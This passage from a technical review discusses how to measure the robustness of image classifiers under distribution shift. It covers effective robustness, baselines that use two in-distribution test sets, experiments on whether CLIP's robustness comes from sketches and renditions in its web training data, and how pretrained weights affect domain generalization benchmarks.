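Taori and colleagues call their measure effective robustness. They start with a set of baseline models, in their case 78 ImageNet classifiers trained without any special technique for robustness. They plot each model's two accuracies on the logit scale and fit w and b by linear regression. Converting the fitted line back to ordinary accuracy gives a baseline function, which returns the expected OOD accuracy for any ID accuracy x:

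β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

The effective robustness of a model f is the part of its OOD accuracy that the baseline does not predict:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it has a positive ρ, measured in percentage points. ρ does not show whether a model is accurate. Taori and colleagues found that training against adversarial examples (images altered to cause mistakes) gave an average ρ of +6.7 points on a test with video frames, but the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than those trained without it.

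Across 204 models, most techniques scored close to zero on natural shifts. The main exceptions were trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set contains. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories scored +2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored +1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from Google scored −0.23. The standard ImageNet training set did not fully describe the training data of any of these models.

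An invented example shows how much the ID test set matters. Suppose the baseline is

logit(OOD accuracy) = logit(ID accuracy) − 1

and a model has 60% OOD accuracy. On one ID test set it scores 75%. The logit of 75% is 1.10, subtracting 1 leaves 0.10, and converting back gives an expected OOD accuracy of 52.5%. The model is 7.5 points above prediction. On another ID test set it scores 85%, which has a logit of 1.73. The expected OOD accuracy is then 67.6%, and the model is 7.6 points below prediction. Its predictions on the OOD test are the same in both cases.

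The example uses the same line for both test sets to keep the arithmetic simple. In practice, each ID test set gets its own line, which corrects for one set being easier. If every baseline model also scored ten points higher on the second set, the second line would be lower and the model's robustness score would hardly change. But a separate line does not help if the model did better on the second set because it had trained on similar data and the baseline models had not.

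Some researchers divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy instead. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, calls this ratio "effective robustness" and warns that it differs from the original definition. The ratio does not remove the effect of ID accuracy. On the invented baseline, it rises from 0.70 for a model with 75% ID accuracy to 0.80 for one with 85%, though neither model has any effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' sense. Ponnock trained small image models to copy the attention maps of a pretrained one. Over fifteen runs, the ratio had a correlation of 0.978 with the length of training, but effective robustness as originally defined trended in the opposite direction. The two measures rank models the same way only when the models have equal or nearly equal ID accuracy.

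*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes that vary continuously in strength, controls for ID accuracy with a partial correlation. The larger models it tested were more accurate under shift, but their higher ID accuracy explained the gain, with no additional effect from parameter count. This control also depends on how well the ID test set matches the models' training data.

### ImageNet and YFCC models change places

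Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the reversal in the invented example happens with real models. They used ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test and compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. The ImageNet group included both ordinary classifiers and CLIP models trained on captions that the researchers made by adding the class name to the phrase "A photo of a", so the two groups did not differ simply in training method.

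YFCC had no ID test set because its images have captions and tags but no class labels. To build one, Shi and colleagues matched the tags to ImageNet class names and kept only images that matched exactly one class. They held out 50 images from each class with at least 100 matches, which gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes.

Each group fell close to its own straight line. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC line was above the ImageNet line except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models looked more robust. With YFCC as the ID test set, the ImageNet line was mostly higher. In both plots, the group that looked more robust was the one whose training data did not match the ID test set. Its models had low ID accuracy for their general ability, so their expected OOD accuracy was also low, and therefore easy to exceed.

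Earlier studies of CLIP had used ImageNet as the only ID test set, which put every model trained on something else at an advantage. The line seems to depend on the data for text as well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) relate a language model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) on one dataset to its loss on another in *LLMs on the Line*. They find that the pretraining data determine the trend, while model size, tokenizer and even architecture generally have limited impact.

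### A baseline with two ID test sets

Shi and colleagues propose controlling for both ID accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first ID test set and y its accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes a plane on the logit scale:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

The researchers fit the three parameters w_x, w_y and b by least-squares regression. To get models with many combinations of x and y, they trained some on 5% to 50% of a single dataset and others on mixtures of two datasets in varying proportions.

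The logits of the invented model's ID accuracies, 75% and 85%, average 1.42. If the plane has both weights equal to ½ and b = −1, the expected OOD accuracy is expit(1.42 − 1), or 60.3%, and the model's score is −0.3 points instead of +7.5 or −7.6.

The same plane explains the reversal between groups. Suppose that models trained on dataset A always score d logits lower on B's test set than on A's, and that models trained on B show the opposite pattern. Among models with equal accuracy on A's test set, the B models have higher accuracy on B's, so the plane puts their OOD accuracy d logits above that of the A models. Among models with equal accuracy on B's test set, the A models are ahead by the same amount. All of the models lie on one plane, and each plot with a single ID test set shows a projection of it.

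Shi and colleagues first tried the method on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of +3.91 points when CIFAR-10 was the only ID test set, and +0.56 with both test sets. Using both also reduced the mean absolute prediction error across all models from 2.22 points to 0.95. On CINIC-10, another test set with the CIFAR-10 classes, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness fell from +2.77 to −0.52.

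They then compared ImageNet models with YFCC models and, in a separate fit, with CLIP models trained on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a large web crawl. The table gives the average effective robustness of the YFCC and LAION models in percentage points. "One ID set" means that ImageNet was the only in-distribution test set.

| OOD test set | YFCC, one ID set | YFCC, two ID sets | LAION, one ID set | LAION, two ID sets |
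|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.69 | −0.16 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | +3.44 | +1.07 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +1.90 | +0.89 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | +3.32 | +1.27 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | +2.59 | +0.77 | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models moved towards zero from below, from −1.57 to +0.07 in the YFCC comparison and from −5.05 to −0.02 in the LAION comparison. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust, in this sense, than standard classifiers. The average of exactly zero for LAION makes the individual scores look a little closer to zero than they are, because small negative scores on three test sets cancel a positive one on ObjectNet.

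These averages come from models that were used to fit the plane. Taori and colleagues had fitted their line only to standard models, so the models being tested could not influence it. Shi and colleagues therefore also scored some existing models that they had left out of the fit. These included OpenCLIP models, public versions of CLIP trained on a LAION collection of 400 million pairs. The OpenCLIP models' average score fell from +22.59 points with one ID test set to +1.30 with two. On ImageNet-R their score fell from +39.80 to +7.49, which is still a sizeable gain.

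The check is good evidence that most of the original gain came from using ImageNet alone. It is imperfect, though, because Shi and colleagues drew their LAION test images from the same 400-million-image collection, so the OpenCLIP models had probably trained on them. Any memorisation would raise the models' LAION accuracy, and therefore the OOD accuracy that the plane predicts for them.

### Can the second test set hide a real difference?

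A plane fitted to two groups of models can absorb a real difference between them. Return to the A and B models, and suppose that something about B's training gives every B model an extra g logits of OOD accuracy at any given x and y. All the models then lie exactly on a different plane:

logit(OOD accuracy) = (½ − g/2d) · logit(x) + (½ + g/2d) · logit(y) − 1 + g/2

Regression would fit this plane and give both groups an effective robustness of zero, whatever the size of g. The difference between a model's two ID accuracies shows which data it was trained on, so it acts as a group label in the regression.

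Results for real models are less regular because the gap d varies from one model to the next. The dataset mixtures also provide intermediate points, but these help little if a model's extra robustness grows in proportion to its share of B data. Scores near zero are therefore expected if CLIP's training has no special effect on robustness, but they could also occur if it has some effect. The method is better at detecting differences between models trained on the same data. SLIP, which adds a second training objective to CLIP, still averaged +3.19 points among YFCC models with both ID test sets. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because SLIP also changes the training images.

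They also explicitly assume that all the training distributions are closer to one another than to the OOD test data. Both ID test sets count as roughly in-distribution for every model only if this assumption holds. They argue that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION all consist of ordinary images from the internet, unlike ImageNet-Sketch. They do not measure any of these distances, and they list the effect of differences between the ID test sets as a question they have not studied.

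The assumption may not hold for some of the comparisons. Miller and colleagues note that the images in CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, so this test set is probably closer to the ImageNet models' training data than CIFAR-10 is. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found enough artistic renditions in LAION to train models on those alone.

The quality of Shi and colleagues' fits supports the same conclusion. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone predicted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2 (R² = 0.992) and fairly well on ObjectNet (0.849), but poorly on ImageNet-R (0.216) and ImageNet-Sketch (0.281). Adding LAION accuracy as a predictor raised the last two values to 0.982 and 0.937. In the YFCC comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone gave an R² of 0.879 on ImageNet-R and 0.928 on ImageNet-Sketch. One would expect this pattern if models had learned much more about drawings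 and paintings from LAION than from ImageNet or YFCC.

If the LAION test set also contains drawings, controlling for accuracy on it removes part of the skill that the OOD test was meant to measure. This adjustment is appropriate for comparing training methods, but not for choosing a model to label sketches.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, acknowledge Shi and colleagues' result but keep ImageNet as the only reference, because the differences between models appear when it is the reference. Zero-shot CLIP models with varied pretraining data were the most robust for every architecture they tried, by both effective robustness and the ratio of accuracies. Models trained only on ImageNet typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets. These findings are compatible with Shi and colleagues' numbers because the two papers address different questions.

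Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, fitted linear probes to 15 pretrained networks using one dataset of white blood cells and tested the probes on three others. For DinoBloom, a family of networks pretrained on blood cells, the labels "in-distribution" and "shifted" are nearly reversed, because its pretraining data included all three "shifted" datasets but not the source dataset. The largest DinoBloom network ranked first of the 15 on the source dataset and tenth on one of the shifted datasets. Sharma and Tapadiva say they cannot separate the effect of this exposure from the effect of different scanners with their data.

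A second ID test set would be hard to use here anyway. The networks' macro-F1 scores (an average over the classes, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.980 to 0.997 on the source data and from 0.386 to 0.704 on that target. ID scores this close together give a baseline very little information for predicting the OOD scores.

### The cost of more than two sources

The formula extends easily to k training datasets, with one ID accuracy and one weight for each, but fitting it is difficult. Shi and colleagues trained 54 models on mixtures of ImageNet and YFCC and 56 on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, and they say that more datasets would require more models and could be costly. Ten sources form 45 pairs, so if each pair needed 54 mixtures, the baseline would take 2,430 training runs. A more efficient design could probably use fewer, but they leave that to future work.

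Each source also needs its own labelled test set. Matching captions to class names takes little work, but it selects images whose text names exactly one class, and these may be easier or more conventional than the rest of a crawl. It also leaves out many classes: the YFCC test set covers 451 of ImageNet's 1,000 and the LAION test set covers 408. Each comparison can use only the classes that all its test sets share.

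Effective robustness scores can be distorted when the fine-tuning and test datasets have different classes. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) computed these scores after fine-tuning on each of several ImageNet variants, some of which lack classes found in others. All the average scores were negative, which the paper attributes to the missing classes. A model fine-tuned on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R can do badly on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-Sketch even if it isn't especially sensitive to drawings.

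The method also requires full knowledge of every model's training distribution, so Shi and colleagues say it does not apply directly to large models with private data. Even for open models, the training distribution can be unclear. For instance, a network made by averaging the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version was not itself trained on any data, so it is unclear which test set or combination of test sets should count as in-distribution for it.

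## Does web-scale pretraining turn shifted image tests into familiar data?

A typical ImageNet classifier is about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6. They also lose much less accuracy on sketches, renditions and photographs taken from odd angles. Shi and colleagues' comparison suggests that most of this advantage depends on which test set counts as in-distribution, but it does not identify what CLIP learned from web data that it could not have learned from ImageNet. Since 2022, several groups have investigated this by retraining CLIP on altered data. One possible explanation is that the web crawl contains many sketches and paintings, so the shifted tests are familiar to CLIP but not to ImageNet models.

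### 2022: the training distribution

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) listed five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the text used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a model to match each image to its own caption rather than to others. The paper measured effective robustness with ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set. Size could be ruled out immediately because it moves a model along the trend line, not off it.

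To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images with their captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. On most shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but didn't add effective robustness.

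This comparison is weak on some of the tests. The CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet but only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and trend lines from different training sets converge as accuracy approaches chance. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection on which CLIP does show extra robustness. They took a network pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

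The other two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, did not explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with prompts, any gain in effective robustness came with a loss of accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Contrastive methods applied to ImageNet's images gave little or no robustness. That left the training distribution, and switching from ImageNet to YFCC did change robustness. But "training distribution" covers every aspect of which images are in the set, and Fang and colleagues did not identify which one mattered.

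Later that year, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six sources of captioned images:

- YFCC, from Flickr (15 million pairs)
- LAION, from a general web crawl (15 million)
- Shutterstock, a stock photo site (15 million)
- Conceptual Captions, from unspecified web pages (12 million)
- RedCaps, from 350 Reddit communities (12 million)
- WIT, from Wikipedia (5 million)

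They defined a shift as a difference between two test sets, with ImageNet as the reference.

No pretraining source was best on every shift. Models trained on any of the six sources fell on the same accuracy line on ImageNet-V2. Shutterstock gave the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three.

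With 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, the line fell between the lines for the two sources alone, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Using all 30 million pairs did not move the line.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes and a linear classifier. On the probit scale, the line between the two accuracies passes through the point for random guessing, and its slope is

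slope = (cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂) / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁)

Here θ is the direction that separates the classes in the training data. θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding directions for the reference test and the shifted test. ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure the strength of the difference between classes relative to the noise in each test. The cosines measure how closely the training data resemble each test, and the number of training examples cancels out.

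Suppose the two tests are equally noisy and guessing gives 50% accuracy on the shifted test. A training set with cosines of 0.9 to the reference test and 0.3 to the shifted test gives a slope of 1/3, so a model with 80% reference accuracy gets about 61% under shift. With cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, the slope is 0.75, and a model with the same reference accuracy gets about 74%. In this example, the second training set produces a more robust model only because it is more like the shifted test. Mixing two training sets averages their directions, which puts the slope between the original two.

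The experiments are consistent with this explanation, since stock images might well include more illustrations than Flickr photographs do. But Nguyen and colleagues did not count the sketches in each source, so their results do not show that sketches were responsible.

### 2023: removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked how many test images had near-duplicates in LAION, a web crawl of 400 million image-text pairs, and in ImageNet's training set. Of the 50,889 ImageNet-Sketch images, 1,553 had near-duplicates in LAION and only 18 had them in ImageNet's training set. The pattern reversed for ImageNet's validation images, of which 70 had near-duplicates in LAION and 1,336 in ImageNet's training set.

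To measure looser resemblance, they passed every image through an existing CLIP model, which turns it into a list of numbers (an embedding). The similarity s(t, x) of a test image t and a training image x is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it lies between −1 and 1. Images with high similarity tend to share both content and style. A test image's similarity to a whole dataset D is that of its nearest neighbour:

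s*(t, D) = the largest s(t, x) over all x in D

Similarity to the nearest training image predicted accuracy well. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when that similarity was 0.38, and up to 69% when the crawl contained a duplicate. The correlation alone doesn't show that similarity caused the higher accuracy, because common subjects may be both frequent on the web and easy to recognise. The researchers therefore deleted images and retrained. Deleting the images most similar to a test set reduced accuracy on it much faster than deleting images at random. Deleting the least similar images, about half of a deduplicated LAION collection, did not reduce average accuracy across six ImageNet test sets (50.71% against 50.67%).

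Deletion on that scale removes far more than near matches, so the main experiment was more selective. For each test image, ImageNet's nearest neighbour sets a limit, and any LAION image closer than that has to go:

delete x if s(t, x) > s*(t, ImageNet) for some test image t

The original dataset combined the deduplicated LAION collection with ImageNet's training set, about 201 million images. After pruning, no remaining image is closer to a test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet's training set. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent after retraining from scratch.

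| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | none | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 43.99 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 44.12 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 45.08 |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 44.39 |

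Pruning the training data against all six test sets removed about 6% of it and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on sketches, 5.0 points on renditions and almost nothing elsewhere. According to the ImageNet trend line, a model with 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet should get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained on data pruned against that test set got 44.78%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images highly similar to the test images contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main reason for it.

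The procedure matches the two training sets on how similar the nearest image is to each test image, but not on how many similar images they contain. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images with at least 90% of the permitted similarity to a test image, while ImageNet had 131,087. The procedure also measures similarity with a CLIP model. A larger CLIP model gave similar results, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 across the test sets, but two CLIP models may well share blind spots.

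The researchers acknowledged a more basic limit, which is that they did not try to remove a whole domain. Doing so would have required a classifier that could label every image, and it is hard to say where a domain such as "sketch" ends. Even if the pruning removed dog sketches that resembled a test sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the training set, and CLIP might have learned from them how sketches work in general.

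### 2024: removing the whole domain

A year later, the same five researchers and two colleagues built the classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted images by texture into three groups. Natural images keep fine-grained texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, have flat or simplified textures. Ambiguous images have elements of both or of neither.

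One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of twelve test sets. The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and chose the best one for each domain. They set each classifier's threshold for 98% precision on a validation set, meaning that 98% of the images it accepted were correct. This strict threshold lowered recall, so the classifiers found only 41% of natural images and 35% of renditions.

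At this strict threshold, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With the classifiers' ordinary thresholds, the estimates were 13.9% and 1.2%. Retraining ImageNet classifiers without the non-natural images did not significantly change their accuracy, so sketches and renditions are a fair OOD test for those models.

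The test sets also mixed renditions with natural images. Of 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. In DomainNet, which sorts images of the same classes into six styles, 111 of 1,000 images from the "real" section were renditions, and 101 of 1,000 from the painting section were natural. The researchers used the classifiers to make cleaner versions of the tests, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

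They then assembled LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch separately on LAION-Natural and on a random LAION sample of the same size. They also made LAION-Mix for comparison by replacing 13 or 16 million of the natural images with renditions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

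| Training data (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION sample | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Mix with 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Mix with 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, but its accuracy on natural images did not fall. This model, trained on LAION-Natural, scored 21.98% on the original rendition tests, about four points higher than on the cleaned versions, which suggests that stray photographs in the original tests had raised its score.

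LAION-Mix is the better control because it adds only renditions to LAION-Natural, while the random sample also contains ambiguous images. LAION-Mix shows the same effect as the random sample.

The LAION-Natural model could still recognize some renditions. In experiments that added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Some of what models learn from natural images therefore carries over to renditions, though they learn it much more efficiently from renditions themselves.

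### Why the two results are compatible

The results of the 2023 and 2024 experiments seem to conflict because the two procedures removed different images. Familiar images explained little of CLIP's performance on sketches in the 2023 experiment but most of it in the 2024 one. Suppose again that a crawl contains 8 million sketches, 800 of them of violins, and that the test image is a sketch of a violin. The 2023 procedure would delete the violin sketches most like the test image, along with any photographs that were too similar to it. The 2024 procedure would aim to delete all 8 million sketches.

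The 2024 team ran their classifiers on the dataset left after the 2023 pruning. At least 6.4% of its images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. Judging by the shares before and after, the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. The model trained on the pruned dataset could still learn from the remaining renditions that an outline without colour or texture can stand for an object, and it could learn from photographs what a violin looks like.

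The 2023 experiment therefore rules out the simplest form of contamination, in which CLIP does well on sketches mainly because its training data contains nearly the same pictures. It also shows that matching individual images is a poor way to define familiarity for such a model. It does not show that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data, and neither does CLIP's 30-point lead over the ImageNet trend. The rendition tests are in-distribution by style relative to LAION, and CLIP's effective robustness on them, measured from ImageNet, partly reflects how many renditions its training data contained.

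This explanation covers only some of the shifted tests. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong) and ObjectNet, models trained on LAION-Natural were about as effectively robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions therefore can't be the reason for CLIP's advantage on these tests. The crawl may contain more unusual viewpoints and backgrounds than ImageNet, which would make these tests familiar in a similar way, but neither experiment tested this by removing such photographs as a group.

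### Classifier errors and model size

On a separate test set, 95% of the images that the natural-image classifier accepted were natural. If that rate held for all of LAION-Natural, nearly 3 million of its images would be renditions or ambiguous. Those images would help the model on renditions, so the measured loss would be too small. Two more annotators relabelled the 3,000 test images. The majority label agreed with the original 93% of the time, and the domain classifiers' precision barely changed. All the annotators were study authors, so this is more a check on consistency than an independent check on where the domain boundary should lie.

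The classifier's low recall is a more serious concern. It rejected more than half of the natural images it was shown, presumably the less typical ones. A wider range of photographs might have helped the model recognize drawings, so 17.81% may underestimate what a model can achieve with natural images alone. Low recall would not explain the rise to 40.78% when renditions replaced 13 million images, because the natural images in LAION-Mix came from the same filtered set.

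The researchers also did not control which objects appeared in each domain, and they expect the mix of classes to differ. If LAION-Rendition had more pictures of the tested objects, part of the gain could come from learning those objects rather than the style. This is somewhat less likely because accuracy on the natural tests didn't rise when renditions replaced photographs.

The models were small by current standards. All used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller networks in the CLIP family, and the largest natural-only training set had 57 million images. The LAION-Natural models were about 40% as accurate as the mixed models on most rendition tests, and this ratio stayed stable as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers see no sign that their findings would fail at larger scales.

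Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) provide indirect support in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet photographs labelled by factors such as pose, background and texture. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trends, while models trained on OpenAI's private data followed different ones. This fits the view that more data from one distribution does not change robustness. But all of those LAION sets contained renditions, and the tests used only photographs. Any claim about whether billions of photographs would teach a large model to recognize sketches is still an extrapolation from the 57 million.

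### 2025: controlled mixtures and unlearning

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran a smaller experiment with tighter control over objects and styles. They began with natural images of every class, mostly from the captioned ImageNet subset that Fang and colleagues had built. To these they added DomainNet images in chosen styles, kept the training sets to comparable sizes, and always tested on the same classes. For sketches, accuracy was as follows:

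- natural images only: 19.5%
- natural images and other styles, but no sketches: 30.1%
- natural images, other styles, and sketches of classes outside the test: 28.1%
- the same with sketches of the tested classes as well: 44.3%

These results support the 2024 finding. Models trained only on natural images did far worse than those trained on any other mixture except a similar one, and adding sketches of the tested classes helped most. But training on paintings, clip art and other styles, without any DomainNet sketches, still closed over 40% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. A style can therefore be partly familiar even if the model has never seen it, which a yes-or-no label for each domain doesn't capture. Such transfer has limits, since models did badly on quickdraw images, which are very rough doodles, even after training on all the other styles.

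Oddly, adding sketches of other classes lowered accuracy slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. The classes with sketches in training were also among the possible answers in the test, so the model could learn that anything sketched belonged to one of them. When they used sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. The 2023 study had left open whether sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can teach a model to recognise sketches of dogs. They can help, provided the model does not learn to associate sketches with cats. This also makes it more plausible that the sketches left after the 2023 pruning accounted for much of the model's accuracy.

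The same pattern appeared with other base datasets, other image networks and a different contrastive loss. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the styles in the training data became more varied, but CLIP remained more robust than they were. This is some evidence against Fang and colleagues' view that training with text adds almost nothing once the images are the same.

Removing a domain from the training data and retraining takes a lot of compute. The 2024 team needed about 8,000 GPU-hours for about 28 small models. Researchers can instead build new tests for web-scale vision models, such as the OOD benchmark *LAION-C* (2025), or try to make a trained model forget a domain.

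*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took the second route with DomainNet. The researchers continued training a CLIP model on 595,000 general image-text pairs while also training its image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 64.3% to 53.0% on its clip art. A control model trained only on the general pairs scored 57.2% on sketches and 67.0% on clip art.

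Unlearning was not very selective. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, compared with 52.0% for the control, and accuracy on DomainNet's real photographs fell by seven points. On ImageNet-Sketch, the model still scored 30.7%, close to the original model's 32.3% and the control's 31.5%. That score should have fallen far more if the model had lost the ability to recognize sketches. Son and colleagues describe unlearning as an approximation to a model that never saw the domain. For sketches, the approximation seems loose, because most of what the model lost was specific to DomainNet.

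## What do domain generalization benchmarks measure when methods start from pretrained weights?

Deleting renditions from CLIP's pretraining data tests CLIP itself. Research on domain generalization instead compares methods for training a model after pretraining. Researchers use each method to train a model on several kinds of labelled data, then test it on a different kind. They compare the methods on shared benchmarks and almost always start from pretrained weights, so a score reflects both what the model learned from the labelled data and what the weights already contained.

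### The task and the DomainBed protocol

A domain generalization benchmark contains images of the same classes in several domains. PACS, for example, contains 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains a network on three domains and tests it on the fourth, repeats this with each domain as the test domain, and averages the four accuracies. The training data come from distributions P₁, …, P_M, and the aim is to find a classifier with the lowest expected loss on a different distribution, P_test, from which the method receives no data.

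Many comparisons follow DomainBed, a protocol that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. As *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it, DomainBed fixes the network, the data splits and the random alterations of training images. For each method and test domain, it trains 60 models, using 20 random sets of training settings with three random seeds each. It then picks the settings that do best on held-back images from the training domains, so the test domain should play no part in the choice.

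Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the simplest method in DomainBed, pools the training domains and minimises the average loss. Other methods add to ERM. For example, CORAL makes the statistics of the network's features match across domains, and SWAD averages the network's weights over part of the training run.

The network usually starts from weights trained on labeled ImageNet images. This practice dates from the baseline published with PACS, and later papers followed it to keep their results comparable. The formal definition of the task doesn't include these weights, so photographs count as an unseen domain for a network trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches, even if it was first trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs.

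### How a method can get credit for pretraining

Suppose plain fine-tuning scores 85% on held-out photographs. Method A trains the network to rely on outlines, which all the training domains share, and gains 2 points. Method B only penalises changes to the pretrained weights. The network learns less from the training domains but keeps more of what it learned about photographs in pretraining, and B gains 5 points, so the benchmark ranks it above A. If both methods started from random weights, A might still gain 2 points, but B would have no pretrained features to preserve.

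On real benchmarks, changing the pretrained network can matter far more than changing the method. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya et al., 2023) compared the two. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects in four styles, a ResNet-50 scored 62.7% with ERM and 64.7% with the best published algorithm. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 87.4% with ERM. Across four benchmarks, the best algorithm added 1 to 2 points to ERM, and the best pretrained model scored 5 to 23 points above the best algorithm. The transformer was also a bigger network, so we can't attribute the whole gain to its pretraining data.

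Naganuma and colleagues excluded models pretrained on LAION from their main results because its billions of web images might include the test data. They used ImageNet models to keep the overlap small. But ImageNet closely matches test domains made of photographs.

### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues looked for the influence of ImageNet by comparing linear probing with fine-tuning on the same ResNet-50. With enough training data, fine-tuning should be more accurate because it can adapt the features as well as the last layer. If linear probing is more accurate, the pretrained features suited the test domain better than those learned from the training domains. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

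| Benchmark | What varies between domains | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Test domains where linear probing won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | style | 67.3 | 85.3 | photographs |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 76.0 | 77.1 | PASCAL VOC, Caltech |
| OfficeHome | style | 67.9 | 65.5 | art, product, real |
| DomainNet | style | 32.6 | 41.5 | real |
| NICO++ | background of the photographs | 74.1 | 76.1 | grass, outdoor |

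Fine-tuning has a higher average than linear probing on four of the five benchmarks, but most of the domains where linear probing does better consist of photographs. On PACS photographs, the linear probe reached 97.7% with features that weren't adjusted on any benchmark images. On PACS sketches, it scored 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for fine-tuning, so adjusting the features on the training domains helped a lot there.

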